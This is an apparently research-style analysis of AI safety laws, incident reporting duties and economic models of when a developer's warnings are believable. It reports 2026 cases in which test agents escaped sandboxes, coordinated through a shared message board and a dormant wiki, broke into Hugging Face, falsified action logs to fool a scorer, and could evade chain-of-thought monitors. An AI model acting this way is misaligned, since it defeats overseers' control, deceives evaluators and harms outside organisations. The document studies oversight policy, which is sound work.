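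The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public got no official interpretation of the disputed rule. The advocacy group ARI had predicted something close to this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expecting enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

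The argument resumed in July, when two other OpenAI models reportedly worked independently for days while breaking into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. But one was the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and the other an unreleased system described as even more capable, so their behaviour doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

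The second accusation, in September, concerned the legal framework that OpenAI had published in May. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to assigning each new model a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the law during the year.

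OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, and it described the legal framework as an explanation of how its practices match the regulations. That answers only part of the complaint, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have a better defence in the legal framework's wording, which commits it to using risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". A court would have to decide whether that phrase excuses omitting the tiers for three releases in a row.

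### What outsiders can compare

The Midas Project could make both accusations because OpenAI had published a rule and an account of a release, which anyone could compare. This kind of check can reveal a missing risk tier or a promised safeguard that a company did not apply, but not whether the company measured the model's abilities correctly.

In the February dispute, OpenAI's defence depended on its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project doubted the claim, partly because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. But no one with only the published documents, including the Midas Project, could examine OpenAI's internal evidence.

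Two xAI releases show the difference between these problems more clearly. In August 2025, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the rule did not apply to a model made for coding. Anyone who read both documents could see the conflict. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a reported score of 49%, just within the limit, but someone would have had to repeat the test to check that score.

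Readers may not know which model a company tested. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the release, it announced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, Google had pointed to tests of a different model. Gallagher infers this from the timing and performance, and Google's published documents neither confirm nor rule it out.

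Strict rules also put the most pressure on measurements. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a costly slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But if a company did give in to such pressure, its system card would still be consistent with its framework, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

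### Disclosures against a company's interest

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look worse. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. But it also said that most of the evidence came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, that the problem might be limited to simpler reasoning, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

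This admission is more believable than many warnings because few customers would pay more for a model that can hide its reasoning from its developer. OpenAI also gave Astra its highest rating for cyber danger, "critical", but that rating could attract customers because it also indicates how capable the model is.

The finding is also relevant to the risk tiers that OpenAI left out. OpenAI's legal framework includes the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in its description of the second tier for loss of control. A model must evade detection reliably and across a variety of evaluation methods to reach that tier, so this result alone doesn't place Astra there. OpenAI reported this worrying evidence without the judgment about risk tiers that was supposed to accompany it under the framework.

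OpenAI's admission is hard to attribute to SB 53. The law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which may have encouraged OpenAI to include the result. But Google and Anthropic published uncomfortable findings about their own models in 2025, before California required such reports.

Candour can also expose a developer to accusations under these rules. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity even though it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. If it had waited for such evidence, the rule about extra safeguards would not have applied, and the Midas Project would have had no basis in February for saying that OpenAI had broken a promise.

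## Did incident reporting give warning of the AI agent attacks of 2026?

The reporting duties had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face found the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI told the EU afterwards, and California did not require a report.

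More cases emerged over the following months, including one at Anthropic. GovAI points out that the public heard about all of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies or the breached companies. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports.

### How the attack on Hugging Face unfolded

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. It had placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the agent off the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in a shared internal service, used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet,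 and attacked Hugging Face for information that might help them pass.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

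Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the shared internal service, and shuts it down |
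| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
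| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| Date not given | OpenAI reports the attack to the AI Office |
| September | California's Attorney General opens an investigation |
| 16 November | The Attorney General sues OpenAI |

More than six weeks before the attack, some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were getting out. But when OpenAI's security leaders dealt with the takeover of the internal service on 5 July, they did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the company that makes the software. The agents found another way out within a day of the tests restarting.

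Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. Its investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced some while dealing with its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. According to DW, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue said his company had already suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

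OpenAI might have known sooner if it had been running its existing chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI refined its monitoring techniques with hindsight. Küsters is more sceptical, arguing in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting bad behaviour in a single record is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions of them.

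The account of who knew what, and when, is self-reported. METR's investigation was closer to an independent check, but it did not cover that account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May. It could also redact almost anything that was not already public, although METR says its report discloses any redactions that were important to the conclusions. OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope, and METR did not check the claims in the technical report. The security company CrowdStrike validated some of OpenAI's findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

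The investigation also depended on staff who were willing to talk. In October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. Even if that is true, the firings could make other employees more careful about what they tell outside investigators.

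### Why California required no report

California said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reason is clear for three of the law's four kinds of incident. The published accounts describe no theft of model weights and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

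It is harder to judge whether the fourth kind of incident occurred, in which a model deceives its developer. METR found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions because they believed an automated scorer would read them. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some false entries, though always on a small scale. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exemption for tests designed to elicit deception might not apply.

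OpenAI would still have had to report only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It could argue that a few false entries in a test log show no such increase. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models are nearing a level of capability that could allow real loss of control. A court could plausibly decide either way, and OpenAI had no duty to explain to anyone how it interpreted the requirement.

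California's one other possible source of warning was the confidential summaries about internal use that OpenAI must send to Cal OES. The model that caused most of the damage existed only for internal research, so a summary covering the spring could have mentioned that agents were reaching the internet. But OpenAI would have had to treat those events as part of a risk assessment, which is doubtful because its own security leaders had not grasped their importance.

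*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) was already using the attack in July to argue for better rules on sharing information. Pho reports that Scott Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

### Why OpenAI reported the attack to the EU

OpenAI notified the EU, but news reports disagreed about what it had reported. In early September, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relayed a Reuters story that the Commission had received a report about an incident different from the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki incident. Euractiv's account is probably right,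 because it is later and matches GovAI's.

If the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applied and ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when it arrived, so nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether it was on time.

One likely reason for the different treatment is that the EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property even when nobody is hurt. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests others. Under the Code, OpenAI could report without admitting wrongdoing. It had also just called for more openness about such events, so arguing that it owed no report would have looked bad. Hennis assumed that the report concerned the wiki, but the reasoning applies at least as well to the Hugging Face attack.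 OpenAI may also have had little left to hide by the time it filed, since that attack had been public since 21 July.

### The dispute over whether EU law required it

The main argument against a duty to report is that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules, and the lawyers cited by Constantin also think the exemption covers testing. The research model fits the exemption well because OpenAI never meant to release it.

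The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe and therefore has a duty to report serious incidents involving it. Sol played a small part in the attack. Its agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data into a public dataset. The duty seems to apply even if OpenAI argues that these agents lacked the safeguards in its customers' version, because the Act regulates the model, and removing Sol's safeguards does not obviously make it a different model. But if only Sol's actions count, OpenAI would have less harm to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* similarly notes that the rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack.

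The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. The wording seems to describe a company deliberately trying out its model in the world, which OpenAI did not intend to do. But the exemption is presumably meant to spare companies from regulation while their experiments can't hurt anyone else, and that stopped being true once the agents reached Hugging Face.

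Even if the Act applies, it is unclear whether the attack caused serious harm to property. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, along with limited internal data. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined. Bastians and Herbosch consider the attack reportable, but no court or regulator has published a ruling on this question.

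This uncertainty limits what anyone can learn from OpenAI's report. If OpenAI filed because it believed the law required it to, the reporting requirement worked, at least after the incident. If it filed to protect its reputation, it might not report an attack that nobody else had noticed.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

OpenAI's handling of RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, partly supports that worry. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaw.

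A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal report. Euractiv presented this in its headline as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but wrote in the article that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. If OpenAI's version is right, there was probably nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt that caused no serious harm would be a near miss, which the Act does not require companies to report. Either way, the AI Office seems to have had no company report to compare with the researchers' account.

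OpenAI may have been entitled to say nothing about its agents' activity on the German wiki in the spring. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and it is hard to describe messages on an abandoned website as serious harm to property. But a regulator looking for early signs of trouble would have wanted to know, because the agents were using the wiki to talk to one another without permission, much as they did before attacking Hugging Face. According to Hennis, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the activity for weeks before saying anything publicly.

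In September, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by AI models and that it was working with dozens of government agencies on the issue, PYMNTS reports. In mid-September it published more cases and a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster. By 30 September it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about cases in which its models had bypassed security controls, may have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website. Duball adds that agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

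The notices suggest how much activity a narrow definition of an incident can leave out. They went out after outsiders had begun to expose OpenAI's cases, so they are weak evidence that the company would have volunteered the same information earlier.

### The Anthropic case

Constantin recounts that an Anthropic model also gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations over the summer. The incident belongs to the same debate about testing because, as in OpenAI's case, the model got into real systems that were not supposed to be part of the exercise.

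Much less is public about this case than about the Hugging Face case, and it would be unfair to assume that Anthropic behaved the same way. California probably didn't require a report here either, and the EU's testing exemption raises the same doubts as before.

According to Uuk, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened and which had affected the EU. A working reporting system would already have given it at least a rough count.

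### California sues OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. He announced a lawsuit on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The claims below are allegations that no court has yet tested.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unfair competition, including misleading business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Section 17200 can also cover a practice that breaks another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle enter the case under that section.

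Bonta could hardly have sued over a missing incident report when the state had said that the attack did not require one. His allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies do resemble violations of other parts of SB 53. Under that law, however, he would have had to tie the misleading statements to catastrophic risk and show that the policies were part of OpenAI's official framework. He does not have to do either under the older laws, which let him ask a court to order changes as well as penalties.

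Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI's published account, which predates the suit, puts more weight on previously unknown software flaws that the agents combined in unexpected ways. Both positions have some support. The agents did use a previously unknown flaw in July, but OpenAI had found only days earlier that agents in the same kind of test had taken over an internal service, and it restarted the tests anyway.

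The complaint also states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's own timeline differs slightly. According to that timeline, the company's monitoring flagged strange behaviour on 19 July, and it had begun to investigate before Hugging Face's reply established the link on 20 July. OpenAI accepts that it needed information from the victim to understand what its agents had done. The timeline is in one way more damaging than the allegation, because it shows that some employees had known since late May that agents were reaching the internet.

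According to Bonta, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public has only his description of this admission. The introduction to the complaint does not explain what counts as losing control, so the figure could include agents that briefly reached a web page as well as serious attacks. It also can't be compared with the 100 notices, which count affected organisations. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, the public had heard about only a small part of what was happening, and California's definition probably excluded nearly all of it.

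Finally, Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. By contrast, OpenAI said earlier that it had published a long technical report, let outside researchers examine more than a thousand records and written to the organisations affected. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI shared a lot about one well-known incident and little about the others. The court may have to decide how much more OpenAI must hand over.

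### Four ways a warning can fail

In these cases, warnings failed in four ways:

- **The developer does not know.** Its monitoring misses the event, or the staff who notice it do not tell the people in charge.
- **The law does not require a report.** The event falls outside the definition, or an exemption covers it.
- **The developer does not report.** It knows enough to report but keeps quiet or gives too little detail.
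- **Nobody acts on the report.** The warning reaches someone who could respond, and that person does nothing effective.

A single case can involve several of these.

| Case | How the warning failed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escape in May and June | Senior staff did not know the full story; the law required no report; staff did not act effectively on internal alerts | Whether a confidential summary to Cal OES mentioned it |
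| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know until 19–20 July; California required no report | Whether the EU required one, and when OpenAI filed it |
| RubyGems | OpenAI sent the EU no formal report; the law may not have required one | Whether the agents tried to exploit a flaw, and what OpenAI knew before September |
| German wiki | The law probably required no report; OpenAI reportedly kept quiet for weeks | Whether the EU received a report, on which press accounts conflict |
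| Anthropic's access to three organisations | California's law probably required no report | Whether the EU required one, and how soon Anthropic knew |
| More than 80 alleged losses of control | California's law probably did not require reports of most of them; OpenAI allegedly withheld details | What counts as a loss of control, and how serious each one was |

The gap in the law affects, or may affect, every case in the table. It also makes deliberate silence hard to identify, because a company breaks no rule by not reporting an event outside the definition. The RubyGems case comes closest to a missing report, but even there OpenAI has a plausible defence.

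The warnings that went unheeded were internal ones at OpenAI. There is no good example of a government ignoring a report. A law can require a company to report what it knows, but in May and June OpenAI did not yet understand the information it had.

Timing would have been a problem even with a broader definition. If California had required a report on the Hugging Face attack, the 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it been in force, would have required a report by 23 July, also too late to help the victim.

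Incident reporting could have given warning only if the law had covered the escapes that came before the attack. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 26 May, California's deadline would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the reporting period had started with the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

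An official who received the earlier report might not have seen the danger either. California requires so little detail that the report might have said only that an agent in a test had reached the internet and exchanged messages with other agents. Cal OES could not have stopped the tests. OpenAI's staff had the power to stop them and far more information than any such report would have contained, but they decided on 27 June that there was no need.

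## Why might a legal duty make a warning more believable?

Wider legal definitions might have produced reports of the escapes that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, but officials would still have had to decide how far to believe those reports, usually without seeing the developer's evidence. Economists have studied much the same problem since the early 1980s, mostly by modelling sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Their models leave out much of what happens inside an AI company, but they show what a legal duty must change to give readers good reason to trust a warning more.

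### How far a warning should move a reader

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a warning as evidence. It is the probability that a developer warns when the danger is real, divided by the probability that it warns when there is no danger. If developers warn equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the warning conveys nothing. Bayes' rule combines the ratio with what the reader believed beforehand:

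odds of danger after the warning = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines a signal as good news about a product if better products are more likely to produce it. Every buyer who was unsure of the product's quality should then think better of it, whether they started out optimistic or pessimistic.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 new models have a certain dangerous ability, so a reader who knows nothing else puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. When warnings are voluntary, developers warn about 50% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones, perhaps because a warning makes the developer look responsible or the model look powerful. Under a legal duty with liability for false statements, they warn about 70% of the dangerous models and only 5% of the safe ones. In a third case, the duty is the same, but developers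 discover only half of the dangers and never warn about the rest.

| Invented case | Warnings about dangerous models | Warnings about safe models | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 50 | 270 | 1.7 | 16% | 7% |
| Duty with liability | 70 | 45 | 14 | 61% | 3% |
| Same duty, half the dangers found | 35 | 45 | 7 | 44% | 7% |

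In the second case, the odds of danger start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 14 gives odds of 14 to 9, or 14 chances in 23, which is 61%. This matches the table, where 70 of the 115 warnings are true.

In this example, the legal duty changes how often developers warn about safe models and how often they report dangerous ones. If developers warned about only 5% of the safe models but still reported only half of the dangerous ones, a warning would raise the chance of danger to 53% and silence would leave it at 6%. If they reported 70% of the dangerous models but still warned about 30% of the safe ones, a warning would raise the chance only to 21%, and silence would leave it at 5%. The ban on false statements therefore does the most to make a warning believable, though the requirement to report does more to make silence reassuring.

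In the third case, where developers find only half the dangers, a warning keeps much of its force, but silence is no more reassuring than it was without a law. No reporting duty can fix this by itself, because these developers hide no more of what they know than those in the second case.

These results depend on assumed rates, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the law reduced false warnings only to 15%, a warning would raise the chance of danger to 34% instead of 61%. The economic models help to explain what would raise or lower the rates.

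### What talk can convey without a law

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They found that the sender divides the range of possibilities into bands and in effect reports only which band the truth lies in. They also showed that the sender can convey more when the two parties' interests are closer.

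An invented example shows why bands can remain believable when exact figures can't. A model's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Officials want to match the strictness of their response to the risk, while the developer wants a response 10 points milder. If officials believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a risk of 60 would report 50. Officials would learn to add 10 points, developers would subtract more, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

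Two words can still carry information. Suppose the developer says "low" for any risk up to 70 and "high" for anything above it. Officials respond to the average risk in each band, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer whose risk is exactly 70 wants a response of 60, 10 points milder than its risk. Both responses are 25 points away from that, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong word. Developers with smaller risks prefer "low" and those with larger risks prefer "high", so neither has a reason to lie. If the developer wanted a response only 5 points milder, three bands could work. If it wanted one 25 points milder, even two bands would fail, and officials would do best to ignore what the developer says.

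"High" is more informative than "low" because it narrows the risk to a range of 30 points rather than 70. So when a developer wants lenient treatment, officials learn more from an alarming statement than from a reassuring one, even without a law or any check.

A ban on false statements gives developers a reason not to lie, but it doesn't make lying impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders who can lie at a cost, a case between older theories of cheap talk, where lying costs nothing, and older theories where senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Developers are in this middle position under SB 53, and how far the law moves them away from cheap talk depends on how much a lie is likely to cost them.

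### When silence should count as bad news

If sellers cannot lie, buyers may learn the truth even from sellers who would rather say nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller of apples to explain this. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say "at least six" or say nothing, but may not overstate the number.

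A seller whose box holds 100 apples will say so, to get the full price. Buyers who hear nothing therefore know the box holds fewer than 100. A seller with 99 will then also speak up, to avoid being taken for someone with fewer. The same reasoning applies to 98, and so on down. Only a seller with an empty box has no reason to speak, so buyers take silence to mean the box is empty. Economists call this unravelling. It also applies to partial statements. Buyers understand "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

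Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Buyers adopt what he calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything left out is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer published its model's results on cyberattacks but omitted those on biological weapons, readers would assume the worst about the omitted results.

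Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. A transparency report, which contains only summaries, may put its readers in a similar position. If a company ran 40 tests and described the five that went best, a sceptical reader should assume that the other 35 went no better than the worst of those five. But readers can draw that conclusion only if they know roughly how many tests the company ran.

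If unravelling worked perfectly, a state could ban lies and leave the rest to sceptical readers. Grossman drew that conclusion for cases in which disclosure costs nothing, and he also argued that broad disclosure laws can do harm. Under American securities law, the issuer of a new stock must disclose every material fact. When something goes wrong, buyers can sue over an omitted fact, so companies protect themselves by disclosing so much that readers struggle to find the facts that matter. Grossman urged "extreme caution" in applying his conclusion where disclosure is costly, as it is for an AI developer with bad news.

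His worry about excessive disclosure still applies to a duty to warn. Suppose that developers in the invented example became so afraid of omitting something that they warned about 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones. The chance that a model was dangerous would then rise to only 14% after a warning, less than when warnings were voluntary, although silence would be more reassuring, with a 3% chance of danger. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers exaggeration as well as omission, which should limit this effect. However, a long list of hedged risks might contain nothing false and still not be very useful.

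Unravelling also requires that someone can check a statement later. Grossman's examples of checkable claims include the weight of a diamond and a doctor's class standing at medical school. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify, and so is a developer's claim that its remaining risk is acceptable. A score on a named test can be checked, but only by someone with access to the same version of the model.

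Grossman showed that a warranty can substitute for disclosure when quality is hard to verify. Buyers can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows that the car is good loses little by promising to pay for breakdowns, so buyers suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model causes. That might make its statements about ordinary harms more believable. The promise would be weakest for the catastrophes that the state laws cover, because a company with $2 billion in revenue could not pay for a disaster costing many times as much.

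### When readers cannot tell what a developer knows

The apple buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom made a stronger assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Readers of an AI company's documents usually can't verify such a claim, and they may not know whether the company ran a particular test.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. In the model that later researchers took from his work, investors cannot tell whether a manager has learned anything, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

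The effect can be large. In another invented example, 10% of models are dangerous, testing always reveals the danger, and developers publish only clean results. If readers know that every developer tests, they can conclude that a silent developer's model is dangerous. If developers test only 90% of models, a silent developer's model has a 53% chance of being dangerous. If they test only half, the chance falls to 18%, because most of the silent developers haven't tested. Developers that hide bad results therefore benefit when others don't test.

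A transparency report can make some omissions easier to detect, because a reader who knows which tests the company's framework calls for can notice if one is missing. Readers have no comparable way to tell whether an incident has gone unreported.

Withheld information sometimes comes out later. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, notes that when investors learn of bad news from someone else and managers then produce information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared, the managers probably had it all along. Suppose outside researchers found that Tern, a model made by the invented company Halden, gave dangerous help with nerve agents. If Halden responded with an internal test from months earlier that showed a smaller danger, readers would learn something about Tern, but they would also learn that Halden had kept the test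 to itself.

Silence is a bad sign in Grossman's apple market, but in the first invented example it lowered the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 3%. The effect depends on which kind of news people expect to hear. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a company that faces lawsuits if it conceals bad news. Silence counts against a company when investors expect companies to announce any good news they have, and in its favour when investors expect them to announce any bad news.

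The reporting laws create the second situation for incidents. Its drawback is that a company with bad news can stay silent too, even though it couldn't fake verifiable good news. Marinovic and Varas explain that once investors reward silence, such a company has more to gain by keeping quiet, so in their model companies reveal bad news only some of the time. The better a reporting law works, the more reassuring silence becomes, and the more a dishonest developer gains by staying silent.

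### When honesty pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when people will report harm they have caused. In their model, an authority examines some of the people who report nothing and penalises any offender it finds. People who confess pay a smaller penalty and are not examined. An offender confesses if that smaller penalty is no greater than the chance of examination multiplied by the full penalty. With a 10% chance of examination and a full penalty of $1 million, an offender will confess if the penalty for confessing is $100,000 or less.

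The authority saves money under this system because it doesn't have to examine anyone who confesses. It must still examine some of the people who don't, because offenders with no chance of being examined would have no reason to confess and accept even the smallest penalty. Kaplow and Shavell show that the best level of examination in their model is always above zero.

SB 53 charges nothing for filing a report, but an honest report can still be expensive. It may delay a release, drive away customers, attract officials' attention or help someone who is suing the company. A developer that cares only about money will therefore be honest if:

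chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding

Suppose that Halden finds a danger in Tern, and that reporting it would delay the release and cost $5 million in profit. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so if there is a 10% chance that someone will expose the omission, the expected penalty is $100,000, a fiftieth of what Halden gains by hiding the danger. Even if exposure were certain, Halden would still gain $4 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make hiding the danger unprofitable.

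| Maximum fine for Halden | Expected fine at a 10% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to outweigh a $5 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | $100,000 | Impossible |
| New York, $3 million for a later violation | $300,000 | Impossible |
| EU, $60 million | $6 million | More than 8.3% |

These figures count only fines for a single violation. Halden could also lose customers, investors and staff if it were caught. If those losses came to $200 million, honesty would be more profitable once the chance of detection passed 2.5%. California's fine would lower that threshold only to 2.49%, so the fine itself would hardly change the incentives of a company like Halden.

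The duty can matter much more by making detection more likely, since it gives outsiders documents to compare and protects some employees who speak up. If these rules raised the chance of exposure from 1% to 5%, Halden's expected loss would rise from about $2 million to about $10 million, and hiding the danger would no longer be profitable. A legal duty may also make exposure more damaging, since customers might forgive a company more easily for a vague blog post than for breaking the law.

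The chance of detection is also smaller than the chance of an investigation. Kaplow and Shavell allow for examiners who mistakenly clear a guilty party, and these mistakes reduce the expected penalty. If officials investigated 20% of reports and missed half of the omissions in them, the chance of detection would be 10%. A regulator that can ask questions but cannot test the model or read the logs would probably miss a larger share.

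Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons why some people still fail to report:

- the law may reward confession too little;
- people may underestimate the penalty or the chance of getting caught, or may not realise what they have done, like a firm that doesn't know it is using a regulated toxic chemical;
- some people may know that detection is unlikely in their own case.

OpenAI's security leaders were in a position similar to that firm's in early July 2026, when they did not yet understand what the company's agents had been doing. A larger fine can't make a company report what it doesn't know, though it might give the company a reason to investigate more carefully.

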